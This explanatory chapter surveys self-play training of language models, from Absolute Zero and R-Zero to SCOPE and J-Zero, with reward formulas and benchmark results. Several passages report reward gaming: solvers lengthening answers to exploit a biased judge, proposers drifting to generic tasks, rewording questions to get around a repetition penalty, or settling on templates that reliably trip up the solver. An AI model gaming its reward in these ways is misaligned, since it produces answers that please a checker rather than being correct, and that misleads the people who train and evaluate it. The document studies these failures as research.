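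Among the Coder models, the larger ones gained more. Llama, the weakest model at the start, gained least and produced a passage of reasoning that alarmed the researchers. Most of the improvement was in mathematics, even though every training task was about code. The 7B Coder model also improved on larger tests, where a few lucky answers matter less, rising from 54.0% to 72.6% on a set of 500 competition problems. But individual programming scores sometimes fell. An ordinary 14B model dropped from 78.0% to 70.7% on one test of writing short functions.

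Absolute Zero's best 7B model scored 50.4, 1.8 points above the best earlier model of that size, which was trained on 57,000 human-curated problems. But Absolute Zero's model started from the Coder version of Qwen2.5 7B, and the earlier model started from the ordinary version. When both started from the ordinary version, the model trained on human-curated problems scored 48.6 and Absolute Zero's scored 46.8. Training on human-curated problems also did better on Llama, with 20.5 against 19.2. Absolute Zero did better from the Coder version, where the better of two models trained on 22,000 human-curated programming tasks scored 44.3.

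The claim about transfer from code to mathematics needs a similar correction. Zhao and colleagues report that their 7B models gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics, while models trained on human-curated programming tasks gained an average of 0.65. Most of those other models started from versions that could already follow instructions and were good at mathematics, so they had less room to improve. The two that started from the Coder version gained 3.6 and 4.6 points. The 15.2-point gain is still large compared with these, but the gap is smaller than it is with the 0.65 average.

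Part of the gain probably comes from bringing out abilities the model already had. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B, which learned from about a million worked examples and another 150,000 items for reinforcement learning, scored 46.7 overall. The untuned version scored 46.8 after Absolute Zero trained it on problems it wrote itself. This considerably reduces the need for human-made exercises, but it doesn't show that the self-written problems taught the model much that it hadn't learned in pretraining.

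### What happens if the proposer is left untrained

Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which mattered. They did this only with ordinary Qwen2.5 7B because their resources were limited.

| Version | Programming | Mathematics | Overall | Loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full system | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 | – |
| No training for the proposer | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 | 1.4 |
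| No past tasks in the prompt | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 | 3.0 |
| No induction tasks | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 | 3.0 |
| Deduction tasks only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 | 3.5 |

In the version in the second row, the current model wrote all the tasks, but it was trained only to solve them, with no reward for writing them. The overall score still rose from 39.8 to 45.4, which is 5.6 of the 7.0 points that the full system gained. This is surprising for a method whose main idea is that a model learns to set itself good problems.

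Most of the improvement therefore came from practising on whatever programs the model wrote when prompted, after Python had filtered them and supplied the answers. This did not depend on the proposer's reward. Removing past tasks from the prompt, or induction tasks from training, lowered performance about twice as much as leaving the proposer untrained. People designed both of these features, so in this experiment their choice of task types and prompts mattered more than anything the proposer learned about choosing tasks.

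Zhao and colleagues give a single score for each version, and a model would gain 1.4 points overall by solving about five more of the test's 60 problems from two years of AIME contests. The real effect of training the proposer could therefore easily be smaller or larger. The researchers write that this training "may not be the most critical factor for now", and they suspect that learning to propose and learning to solve may interfere with each other. If so, a better training method could make the proposer more valuable. A longer run could also change the result, since an untrained proposer might keep writing tasks that have become too easy for the solver.

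None of these versions separates the benefit of writing one's own programs from the benefit of the three task types. The closest version replaced the model's initial stock of programs with ones from LeetCode, a website of human-written programming exercises. Compared with starting from the model's own programs, programming scores were higher at first but levelled off at about the same value, and mathematics scores ended up lower. This is some evidence that a model learns better from its own material, although the LeetCode programs were only the starting stock and the model kept adding its own.

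### What "zero data" leaves out

"Zero" refers to the reinforcement learning stage, where nobody supplied problems, answers or worked solutions. The starting model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code, so it could write a Python function and understand an English prompt asking for a challenging one. One task it proposed used Heron's formula, which it recalled from pretraining and which gives the area of a triangle from the lengths of its sides. In another case, it switched to Chinese in the middle of an English explanation, although no training task had involved Chinese.

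The results also depend on the model's earlier training. Before training with Absolute Zero, the Coder version of Qwen2.5 7B scored lower in mathematics than the ordinary version, at 23.9 against 27.5. After both were trained on programs, the Coder version scored slightly higher, at 39.1 against 38.4. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that coding skill helps the loop improve reasoning in general. It also means that whoever selects the pretraining data has a large influence on what the model can propose later.

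Human-written problems also influenced the method indirectly. The researchers decided which versions of the method to keep based on performance, measured partly on standard tests that people had written, though no test problem entered the loop. For example, they left out an extra task type that asked the solver to predict error messages because it brought no noticeable gain on such tests.

### The same loop on real software

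*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) extends the loop from short functions, such as those that sort lists, to existing codebases, the complete source files of real programs. One model again plays both roles, but here the proposer plants bugs and the solver repairs them. Both work in a sealed-off computing environment where they can run commands and edit files.

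The proposer receives a working codebase, introduces a bug, and submits files that define it. The system runs the code to confirm that the bug can be reproduced. The solver then tries to fix the bug, and the bug's tests determine whether the fix is correct. The proposer's reward depends on whether its bug passed the check and on how the solver did, while the solver's reward depends on the tests. Both rewards update the same model.

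The system can turn failed repairs into new tasks. Suppose a planted bug makes an online shop add sales tax twice. The solver removes the second tax but also breaks the rounding of prices, so its repair fails the tests. The system can then give the solver the resulting code as a new "higher-order" bug to fix. This produces tangled bugs that nobody planned, similar to those that accumulate in real software.

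People supply far more of each task here than in Absolute Zero, because they wrote the software that the model breaks. Designers can therefore steer the range of tasks by choosing the codebases. Running the code shows whether a bug exists and whether the tests pass, but not whether the tests cover what the software's users care about. For example, a repair to a shop's software could pass every test and still leave customers with the wrong bill.

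Companies have also begun to describe models as built largely by AI, which can mean something quite different from self-proposed training. In October 2026, *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI* (Constantin, 2026) covered the release of one such model, Flint, by Recursive, a company that wants to build AI that improves itself. According to Recursive's *Introducing Flint*, the model has 40 billion parameters but uses only 2.5 billion for each token, so it runs quickly on a laptop. A small team of people and AI agents built it in under four months using the Eureka Machine, Recursive's system for automated AI research.

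The Eureka Machine works one level above a proposer. It suggests changes to how a model is built or trained, makes and tests them, and uses the results to decide what to try next. For Flint, it searched for a faster architecture and wrote low-level code that speeds the model up on particular chips. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes the system as automating research "for a target objective", and Recursive refers to "target benchmarks" for Flint, so the machine searches for ways to reach a goal it is given.

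Recursive does not say whether a model wrote the tasks that Flint trained on. It credits the Eureka Machine with contributions to Flint's data and training recipes, which could include writing tasks but could equally mean selecting or cleaning existing ones. It describes only one case of self-generated training data, which came after the main training, when the company compressed Flint to take up less memory. To recover lost accuracy, the compressed model trained on responses it had generated earlier, with the uncompressed version as its teacher. The Eureka Machine had found the small set of examples behind those responses. In that stage the model learned to imitate the uncompressed version, and no proposer earned a reward for setting it problems. Flint is therefore an example of automated research but, as far as Recursive describes it, not of the Absolute Zero loop.

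## What the task-writer is rewarded for

A model can write training tasks without receiving any reward for them, as the untrained proposer in Absolute Zero did, but then nothing makes the tasks keep pace with the solver as it improves. To train the proposer, a designer needs a rule that scores each proposed task. Researchers have tried several such rules. They want tasks that teach the solver something useful, but each rule measures a substitute that is easier to compute.

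### Two rules based on difficulty

For each task, Absolute Zero gives the proposer a reward of 1 − p, where p is the fraction of the solver's attempts that are correct. The reward is 0 if p is 0 or 1.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, chose a rule that peaks in the middle. Their system practises on mathematics problems written in ordinary language. It starts with two copies of one model, a solver and a "challenger" (their word for the proposer), and trains them in turn. The challenger earns

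$$r = \max\left(0,\; 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| - \frac{|C|}{B}\right)$$

No program checks the answers here, so p is the share of the solver's ten answers that agree with the most common one. The last term penalizes repetition. The system groups similar questions using BLEU, a score for how many word sequences two texts share. |C| is the size of a question's group and B is the number of questions in the batch, so 25 near-copies in a batch of 100 lose 0.25 points each.

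Suppose the solver attempts a problem eight times. To compare the rules, let p be the share of right answers in both rules, and ignore the repetition penalty.

| Right answers out of eight | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | Variance p(1 − p) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.109 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.109 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the variance of a reward that is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It measures how much the attempts differ in outcome, and GRPO learns only from such differences. R-Zero's rule rises and falls with the variance, while Absolute Zero's gives seven times as much reward for one success as for seven, although the variance is the same in both cases.

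Huang and colleagues justify their rule with a result from earlier work, which shows that the KL divergence between the current solver and an optimal one is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where p is the rate of correct answers and β is a fixed training setting. This bound guarantees the most room for learning at p = 0.5, but a harder problem could still offer more. R-Zero also measures agreement between answers, not the rate of correct ones. If one answer in eight is right and four of the wrong ones match, agreement is 50% and the problem earns the full point.

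Zhao and colleagues write that tasks "of moderate difficulty" earn the most in Absolute Zero. According to their formula, the best-paid task is the hardest one that the solver can solve at all. Chance brings the practice closer to their description. A proposer can't fix the number of successes in advance, and a very hard task often produces none, which pays nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the average payment over eight attempts is

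$$(1-p) - (1-p)^8$$

and this is highest when p is about 0.26. With 64 attempts, the peak would move to about 0.06. The number of trial attempts looks like a matter of computing cost, but it also determines which difficulty pays best.

The choice between the two rules may not matter much. When Chae and colleagues put R-Zero's 50% target into Absolute Zero, accuracy on their validation problems fell by just 2%, though they tested only models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Absolute Zero's rule in effect favours a success rate of about 26%, so the two targets are also closer than they appear from the formulas.

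Rewarding the proposer seems to matter more in R-Zero than in Absolute Zero. With the 4B version of Qwen3, the average on seven mathematics tests rose from 42.6 to 45.0 with an untrained proposer and to 49.9 with a trained one. With the 8B version, it rose from 48.6 to 52.1 and 53.7. Training the proposer supplied about two-thirds of the gain in the smaller model and a third in the larger, compared with a fifth in Absolute Zero. The total gain is less certain, because when Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) reran R-Zero on the 4B model in *Questioning the Questions*, the average rose only from 46.2 to 49.1.

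### Regret

Neither rule distinguishes tasks the solver cannot do yet from impossible ones. Absolute Zero gives no reward for tasks the solver always fails, which avoids rewarding impossible tasks but also discards tasks that a slightly better solver could learn from. R-Zero can reward a task the solver always fails, whether or not it has a solution, if enough of the wrong answers agree. An older rule uses a second learner to distinguish the two kinds of task.

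Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, worked with simulated mazes. The designer fixes the objective, which is to reach a goal square, and an algorithm places the walls. If it places them at random, the result is rarely much of a maze. If it earns points whenever the learner fails, it simply walls off the goal. Their method, PAIRED, trains two learners on the same mazes: a protagonist, which is the one the designer cares about, and an antagonist, which is on the maze-builder's side. The builder's reward is the protagonist's regret,

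$$\text{regret} = U(\text{antagonist}) - U(\text{protagonist})$$

where U is the total reward a learner collects. In a maze with no way through, both learners get nothing and so does the builder. It earns points only for mazes that the antagonist can solve better than the protagonist. Once the protagonist has mastered the easy ones, the builder has to find harder ones. The designer doesn't need to set limits on difficulty, as POET's designers did with their scores of 50 and 300.

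Dennis and colleagues also prove that minimizing worst-case regret selects a policy that succeeds in every environment where success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and that success and failure are clearly separated in reward. Minimizing worst-case loss doesn't guarantee this, because a single impossible maze makes every policy look equally bad. The theorem assumes that regret is calculated perfectly, but PAIRED only estimates it, so the task-writer still gets no reward for a solvable maze that defeats both learners.

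For the estimate, each learner tries the maze several times, and the builder's reward is the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average. If one solver serves as both learners and the same eight attempts count for both, this formula gives exactly the reward used in Absolute Zero. With one success in eight, the best score is 1, the average is 0.125 and the reward is 0.875. That is a fair argument for giving the highest reward to tasks with rare successes, since the solver has shown that it can do the task but usually doesn't.

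A rare success can also be luck. In a maze with two identical doors, where a coin toss decides which one opens, two equally good learners each get out half the time. The antagonist's best score is almost certain to be 1 and the protagonist's average is about 0.5, so the builder earns about 0.5 even though there is nothing to learn from the maze. Absolute Zero bans random programs, but its solver can still guess. If a program scrambles its input through hundreds of tedious steps and returns a digit from 0 to 7, blind guessing succeeds once in eight attempts on average. The proposer would earn about 0.53 for this task, slightly more than for a real reasoning task that the solver gets right half the time.

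### Questions that are hard for the wrong reasons

Running the code at least guarantees that an Absolute Zero task has an answer. R-Zero has no such check, so a badly worded question can earn the same reward as a good one. If the wording of a geometry problem could refer to either of two angles, half the solver's answers may use one and half the other. Agreement is then 50%, which earns the challenger the maximum reward.

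Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, judge whether 200 questions from each of five rounds of R-Zero were valid. A question counted as invalid if it had missing conditions, contradictory assumptions or ambiguous definitions. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth.

R-Zero trains its solver only on questions with intermediate agreement. Huang and colleagues expected this filter to remove ambiguous questions too, because very low agreement often indicates a badly posed problem. The filter improved test scores in their experiments, but Li and colleagues found that only 27.6% of the questions that passed it in the fifth round were valid, a smaller share than before filtering. Both results are possible because the filter removes questions that are too easy to teach anything, and these include many of the clear, valid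 ones.

Li and colleagues tested whether the invalid questions did any harm by training the 4B model on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and then training it again with those 507 repaired. Training on the unrepaired set raised the model's average score only from 46.2 to 46.5, while training on the repaired set raised it to 49.9.

Their remedy, R-Quest, first teaches the solver to answer "INVALID" when a question is flawed, with a penalty for rejecting good ones. The proposer's reward then becomes

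$$r = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2} - u & \text{if } u > \tfrac{1}{2} \\ n \cdot \min(s,\, 1-s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where u is the share of responses that reject the question and s is the agreement among a fresh set of answers. The expression min(s, 1 − s) is R-Zero's difficulty reward divided by two. The factor n is 1 for a new type of question and 0 for a repeated one.

In R-Quest, the factor n replaces R-Zero's repetition penalty, which was easy to get around. That penalty relies on BLEU, which compares wording, so a proposer can generate the same question about a differently named sequence and avoid most of the penalty. In a sample from R-Zero's fifth round, BLEU had split the most common type of question into 22 groups. R-Quest has a frozen copy of the starting model compare each question with eight others from the batch, and a single match sets n to zero. If 10% of the batch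 is of the same type as a question, that question passes about 43% of the time. At 30%, it passes about 6% of the time.

Over five rounds, R-Quest's best average was 51.6, against 49.1 for R-Zero. But R-Quest wasn't entirely self-taught. Its solver learned to recognize invalid questions from examples labelled by GPT-5.6-Sol, a stronger external model, so those labels helped determine which questions counted as good.

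A valid question can also teach the solver little. Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, report that self-written questions can get longer through added story text, without any new mathematical condition. They also note that many different questions can expose the same mistake, so difficulty alone doesn't show what to practise next. In their system, DiagEvo, a separate model compares a failed attempt with one that reached the majority answer and records where the reasoning first went wrong. The challenger then writes some questions that target frequent mistakes and others without a target. With the 8B model, DiagEvo averaged 72.3 on five mathematics tests, compared with 67.8 for R-Zero.

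*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) describes proposers that settle on a few templates that reliably make the solver err or give inconsistent answers. The researchers block a random 15% or 25% of the proposer's vocabulary and change the selection with every batch, so that no fixed phrase is always available. Blocking 25% raised the 8B solver's average from 39.4 to 43.8 but lowered the 4B solver's from 38.3 to 36.5.

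DiagEvo and vocabulary dropout both keep R-Zero's difficulty reward but change the proposer's input or what it can write. This suggests that a designer can fix some of a reward's faults without finding a better formula.

Adding terms to the reward formula doesn't always help, as Absolute Zero's extra rewards for complicated or varied programs showed. Each extra term also gives the task-writer something else to exploit. *Agent0* (2025) describes a system that rewards the task-writer for the solver's uncertainty and for how often the solver uses tools, such as running code. That should encourage tasks that need tools, but it would also reward a task that needs twenty pointless calculations.

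### Paying for improvement

A more direct rule would measure what the solver learns. If J is its score on some test, θ its current parameters and θₓ its parameters after practising on task x, the proposer could earn

$$r(x) = J(\theta_x) - J(\theta)$$

Rules of this kind reward learning progress. Schmidhuber's PowerPlay used an all-or-nothing version, in which a task counted only if the changed solver could do it and the old one couldn't. The coin-toss maze and an impossible task would both earn nothing under such a rule, because practice doesn't help with either.

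The hard part is choosing the test. If J measures success on the new task alone, the proposer could invent endless lists of telephone numbers for the solver to memorize, and the solver would make real but useless progress on each one. If J covers a wide range of problems, somebody has to select them, and one practice task will hardly change the score. Retraining and retesting a large model for every proposal would also be extremely expensive.

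Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSER*, estimate the improvement without carrying out the retraining. Their target is a set of 800 science questions with known answers, taken from a public benchmark. The solver doesn't train on these questions and the proposer never sees them. They only provide a direction. For a small change Δθ in the parameters,

$$J(\theta + \Delta\theta) \approx J(\theta) + \nabla J(\theta)\cdot\Delta\theta$$

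where the gradient ∇J(θ) is the direction in which the score on the 800 questions rises fastest. A practice task helps if it moves the parameters in roughly that direction. The proposer's reward is therefore the cosine of the angle between the gradient and Γ, the direction in which training on the task would push the solver:

$$s = \frac{\nabla J(\theta)\cdot\Gamma}{\lVert\nabla J(\theta)\rVert\,\lVert\Gamma\rVert}$$

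In a toy model with two parameters, suppose the parameters should move in the direction (1, 0) to improve performance on the 800 questions. A task that pushes them in the direction (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.6. One that pushes them in the direction (−0.8, 0.6) scores −0.8, even if the solver gets it right exactly half the time. Chen and colleagues use only the angle of the push because including its length would let the length of the text distort the score.

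In each round, the proposer reads passages from science textbooks and writes questions with reference answers. The solver attempts each question eight times, the score is calculated from those attempts, and both models are then updated. Chen and colleagues designed this method in response to rules that reward a 50% success rate. A question may seem difficult only because its wording is ambiguous or its reference answer is wrong. In one example, based on a passage about how ions cross a cell membrane, the proposer at first asked about "equation (14.2)" without printing it, and gave a wrong answer. After 90 rounds, it wrote out the equation and answered its own question correctly.

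The measured benefit of training the proposer varies. With the 8B model, the mathematics average rose 7.2 points over the starting model when the proposer was trained and 2.6 points when it was frozen. These figures come from single runs, and the standard deviation across three runs of the full method was 2.8 points in that category. With the 4B model, the overall average was nearly the same with a trained proposer (33.5) as with a frozen one (33.2).

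The proposer's rewards were tiny, dropping towards zero within about 20 rounds and staying there, though slightly positive on average. When Chen and colleagues froze the solver, the rewards rose instead, so the proposer could learn to write useful tasks for a fixed solver. In normal training, the solver learns from each batch, so the tasks that were useful to it soon stop being useful.

This rule can still fail if the target is poor. With only 100 or 200 target questions, the 4B model averaged 32.1 and 32.4, below the frozen proposer's result. The proposer was then learning to fit an unreliable sample. The score also shows only that training on a reference answer appears to move the solver in the right direction, not that the answer is true.

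INFUSER restores much of the control over what the solver learns that designers had lost with self-proposed training. People choose the 800 questions that define usefulness, though not the practice questions themselves, and the largest gains came in the fields closest to those 800 questions. The method requires someone to know already what the solver should become good at and to have enough trustworthy examples of it.

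### Asking a model what is interesting

An open-ended system has no such target and is meant to keep finding new things to learn, including ones its designers didn't think of. Difficulty alone is a poor guide to choosing tasks, because endlessly many learnable tasks would interest nobody, such as walking to a spot one centimetre further left than the last one.

*OMNI* (2023) proposes that tasks should be both learnable and interesting, and hands the second judgement to a foundation model, a large model trained on very broad data. People find it hard to define "interesting", let alone measure it, but such a model has read a great deal of what people found worth writing about. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends the idea to tasks whose environments a model writes as code. The system keeps an archive of earlier tasks, finds those most similar to the new one, and asks a model whether the new one is interesting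 by comparison. As a formula, this is a yes-or-no gate:

$$I(x \mid x_1, \dots, x_k) \in \{0, 1\}$$

where x is the new task and x₁ to x_k are its nearest neighbours in the archive. The instructions mention qualities such as being novel, surprising, diverse and worthwhile.

Comparing a task with its neighbours helps filter out near-copies, as R-Quest's pairwise check does, and the separate learnability requirement is meant to exclude tasks that are interesting but impossible to learn. The gate could still pass a task that only sounds original. For example, a race between penguins on a floating piano may seem new from its description but require only the ability to run in a straight line.

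Under this rule, the designer describes which tasks to reward with a few adjectives, where others used a formula. What "worthwhile" means in a particular case depends on the judging model and the human text it learned from. The designer can read the verdicts and revise the instructions, but cannot work out in advance which tasks will pass, as is possible with a formula like 1 − p.

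## Who judges the answer when no program can check it

Absolute Zero can score its own answers because every task is about a program, and it can run the program to check them. Running a program can't check an explanation of a war's causes or a summary of an article, so training a model on such tasks requires another verifier. Researchers have tried verifiers ranging from human-written texts to scores that the model generates itself. Moving along that range gives designers less control over what counts as a good answer.

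### Answers taken from documents

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) takes the right answer from a text. One model both proposes and solves the questions, as in Absolute Zero. As the proposer, it reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents, then writes a question and a reference answer drawn from the passage. As the solver, it sees only the question, which either offers four options or asks for a number, an expression or a short piece of text. A program compares the solver's answer with the reference, accepting equivalent mathematical expressions and otherwise requiring an exact match.

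If a passage mentions that iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, the proposer could ask what fraction of a sample remains after 24 days and give 1/8 as the reference answer. The solver has to know the half-life and do the calculation, and the program accepts 1/8 or 0.125.

Liu and colleagues give two reasons why models that generate both questions and answers tend to stall. Factual errors build up as the model trains on its own mistakes, and a proposer that has only the same information as the solver has trouble generating new questions. Giving the proposer a document that is withheld from the solver helps with both problems.

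The method raised the average score on a set of mathematics and general reasoning tests from 35.8 to 44.9 for the 4B version of Qwen3, and from 43.0 to 48.7 for the 8B version. The proposer and the solver both improved during training. The solver from step 200 answered 55% of the questions written by the step-200 proposer, but 35% of those written at the end of training. The final solver answered 85% of the step-200 proposer's questions.

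The document does not guarantee a correct reference answer, because the model still decides what the passage means. A question counts as valid if it has the right format and a program can parse it. The proposer can therefore misread a passage, as INFUSER's proposer did when it gave a wrong answer to its question about the cell membrane. The proposer's reward offers some protection. If v is the variance of the solver's results, with 1 for a match and 0 for a miss, a valid question earns

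$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{(v-0.25)^2}{0.02}\right)$$

The proposer's reward is 1 when half the solver's attempts match the reference, and about 0.04 when none do. A wrong reference that the solver never produces therefore earns the proposer almost nothing and teaches the solver nothing. But if both roles share a misreading, some of the solver's answers match the wrong reference, and the proposer is still rewarded. The proposer is also rewarded for multiple-choice questions about which the solver knows nothing. If the solver guessed blindly among four options in each of eight attempts, the proposer's reward would average about 0.68.

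Designers choose the library in this method, much as they choose the codebases in Self-play SWE-RL. They can leave out unreliable sources, but they don't read the questions that the model writes from the remaining ones.

### A frozen judge with a checklist

SPICE still needs answers short enough for a program to compare. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) extends self-proposed training to long answers, summaries, plans and other writing. It starts with three copies of one model: a proposer, a solver and a judge. Training updates the proposer and solver but leaves the judge unchanged.

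Each task goes through five steps:

1. The proposer reads an English Wikipedia document, searches for related material and writes a task.
2. The judge rejects the task if it has little to do with the document or refers to things the solver could not identify.
3. The judge writes a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should contain, based on the document.
4. The solver, which has seen neither the document nor the rubric, searches for information and writes an answer.
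5. The judge decides for each item on the checklist whether the answer satisfies it.

If b_k is 1 when the answer satisfies item k and 0 otherwise, and w_k is the item's weight, the score is

$$g = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, b_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Kwan and colleagues give every item the same weight, so an answer that satisfies three of five items scores 0.6. The proposer's reward is highest when the solver's average score is 0.5.

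Both learning models exploited the judge. Without the checks in step 2, the proposer drifted into generic tasks unrelated to the document. The solver's answers kept getting longer, because the judge tends to score long answers higher. To counter this, the researchers multiplied the score by a factor that is 1 up to a certain length and then falls smoothly to almost zero. Freezing the judge keeps its standards from drifting, but its weaknesses also remain for the whole run, so people have to notice them and write rules against them.

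The table gives average scores on eight sets of open-ended tasks. The comparison models trained with the same judge on about 9,000 human-curated prompts, with rubrics from stronger models.

| Starting model | Before training | Curated prompts | SCOPE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.4 | 33.4 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 37.7 | 41.5 | 43.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 30.7 | 39.0 | 38.5 |

Self-written tasks did about as well as curated ones overall and better in creative writing, where Qwen3 8B fell from 24.9 to 21.0 with curated prompts and rose to 28.4 with SCOPE. A different, stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded these tests, so the gains do not come only from fitting the biases of the judge used in training. Two language models can still share a bias, such as one toward long answers.

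Kwan and colleagues found that the judge was limited mainly by how well it wrote the rubric, rather than how well it applied it. For example, a model may reliably detect whether an answer about a volcanic eruption mentions the failed harvest, but omit the harvest when it writes the rubric itself.

In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested how much rubrics help against a judge's biases. They ran the test in November 2026 with nine models as judges. They used 150 examples in which length, formatting or tone could mislead a judge about which answer was better, with 50 examples for each bias. The figures are the share of correct choices, and random guessing would give about 0.5.

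| Possible distraction | Average without rubric | Average with rubric | Range without | Range with |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Length | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.62 | 0.66–0.82 |
| Formatting | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.28–0.52 | 0.50–0.82 |
| Tone | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.48–0.62 | 0.66–0.94 |

Without a rubric, the judges did no better than chance on these examples, and GPT-4o-mini chose correctly only 24% of the time when length was the distraction. Rubrics made every judge more accurate on every bias. With only 50 examples per bias, an individual judge's figure could easily be off by 10 percentage points, but the improvement is too consistent to be luck.

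Even with a rubric, the judges still chose wrongly about a quarter of the time. The examples were picked to be misleading, so the error rate on ordinary answers is probably lower. But reinforcement learning tends to push a model toward misleading answers, because an answer that fools the judge gets as much reward as a good one. Two models built as judges, RM-R1 and Nemotron-BRRM, averaged 0.65 with rubrics, while the general-purpose GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.84.

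### The solver votes on its own answers

In R-Zero, Huang and colleagues treat the most common of the solver's ten answers to a question as the correct one, or pseudo-label, and use neither documents nor a separate judge. From 8,000 candidate questions per round, they keep those where three to seven of the ten answers match the pseudo-label. The solver then trains on these questions, earning 1 point for an answer that matches and 0 for any other.

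A vote can be right even when most answers are wrong, because wrong answers often differ from one another. If four answers out of ten are right and the other six are all different, the vote picks the right answer. It picks a wrong one if more attempts make the same mistake than get the answer right.

For example, suppose a question asks how many lamps stand along a straight 100-metre path, with one every 10 metres and one at each end. The correct answer is 11, but simply dividing 100 by 10 gives 10. If six of the ten answers are "10" and four are "11", the pseudo-label is 10. If the solver's answers split the same way during training, the average reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. Each wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.82 and each right one −1.22, so training makes the solver more likely to repeat the mistake. Once eight or more answers out of ten agree on the mistake,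 the filter discards such questions as too easy, so training no longer reinforces the mistake but doesn't correct it either.

The filter also involves a tradeoff, because the solver can learn only from questions on which its answers differ, and the vote is less likely to be right on those questions than on ones where the answers are unanimous.

Huang and colleagues measured the accuracy of the pseudo-labels on 200 questions from each of the first three rounds, treating GPT-4o's answers as correct.

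| Round | Correct pseudo-labels | Accuracy of the first-round solver |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 79% | 59% |
| 2 | 69% | 53% |
| 3 | 63% | 47% |

The last column shows the same solver's accuracy on each round's questions. The fall in its accuracy suggests that the questions became harder, which would explain at least part of the decline in label accuracy. GPT-4o makes mistakes too, especially on hard or badly worded questions, so the exact percentages are uncertain. No version of the solver got more than 50.5% of the third-round questions right, so its vote, at 63%, was still more accurate than its individual answers. That may be why training on labels with so many errors can still help.

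Self-labelled practice with R-Zero helped at first, including outside mathematics. The 4B model practised only on mathematics problems, but its average on three tests of general reasoning rose from 26.3 to 31.2. Its mathematics average peaked after the third round and fell by about 2.5 points in the fourth, though it stayed above its starting level. The smallest model tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after the first round. Self-labelled practice also seems to be useful preparation for training on correct answers. The 8B model averaged 56.8 when it trained on human-labelled problems after R-Zero, compared with 53.2 when it trained on the human-labelled problems alone.

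*AERO* (2026) reports a steeper decline in another system. With a 7B model, the accuracy of majority-vote labels dropped to 35% by the fifth round. *AERO* attributes the decline to harder questions and warns of "collective hallucinations". The labelling method it proposes remained much more accurate than majority voting, but its accuracy also fell from round to round.

In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), a model's pseudo-labels became more accurate as the model improved. The model starts with some labelled problems and then labels a fixed pool of unlabelled ones over several rounds. R-Zero's questions, by contrast, get harder as the solver improves. But progress can still stall with a fixed pool. When Yu and colleagues ran the same method for longer, a 7B mathematics model's score rose from 45.3 to 50.6 in three rounds and then improved little or fell.

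Another remedy is to have different models check one another. *Co-RL* (Li, 2026) trains several models at once, and each gets its reward from the others. The models share no parameters and can come from different model families. A mistake common in one model may be rare in another, so the others are less likely to reward it. The method raised average scores on seven text-only benchmarks by 3.0% to 8.6% without training on any correct answers, and more varied groups did better. Diversity doesn't protect against mistakes the models share, though, and models trained on much the same text may share quite a few.

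### A judge that learns too

A frozen judge limits how far the solver can improve. Once the judge's scores no longer distinguish the solver's good answers from its very good ones, further training can't favor the better answers. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the judge along with the proposer and the solver.

Judging is sometimes easier than solving. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 1,517 takes a while, but checking that 37 × 41 works takes seconds. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this gap allows a model to supervise its own improvement, even though all its roles draw on the same pretrained knowledge. The paper adds that the gap is small for correcting grammar, and that in healthcare judging may be harder than solving. Progress in the solver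 also doesn't automatically improve the judge.

Chu and colleagues could have let the judge pick the best and worst of the solver's answers and then trained it on those choices, but that would reinforce whatever biases it had. Instead, they build pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how it came about:

- **Solver against proposer.** Both answer the same task. The solver's answer counts as better, because the solver has trained to answer tasks and the proposer only to write them.
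- **In parts against all at once.** The proposer breaks a task into smaller ones, the solver answers each, and the proposer combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than the solver's direct answer.

If J(x, y) is the judge's score for answer y to task x, y⁺ the supposedly better answer and y⁻ the other one, training reduces

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(J(x,y^+) - J(x,y^-)\big)$$

where σ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If the judge scores the better answer one point higher, that probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores the better answer one point lower, the loss is 1.31, which produces a stronger correction.

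In each round, the proposer learns to write tasks on which the solver gets low scores. The solver then trains on the tasks where its scores vary most, and then the judge learns from new pairs. With Qwen3 models, J-Zero beat its baselines by an average of 4.2 points on 11 tests with checkable answers and by 8.0 points on three tests without them. It kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the baselines declined after two. Chu and colleagues found that a frozen judge did worse, so updating the judge seems to account for much of J-Zero's advantage.

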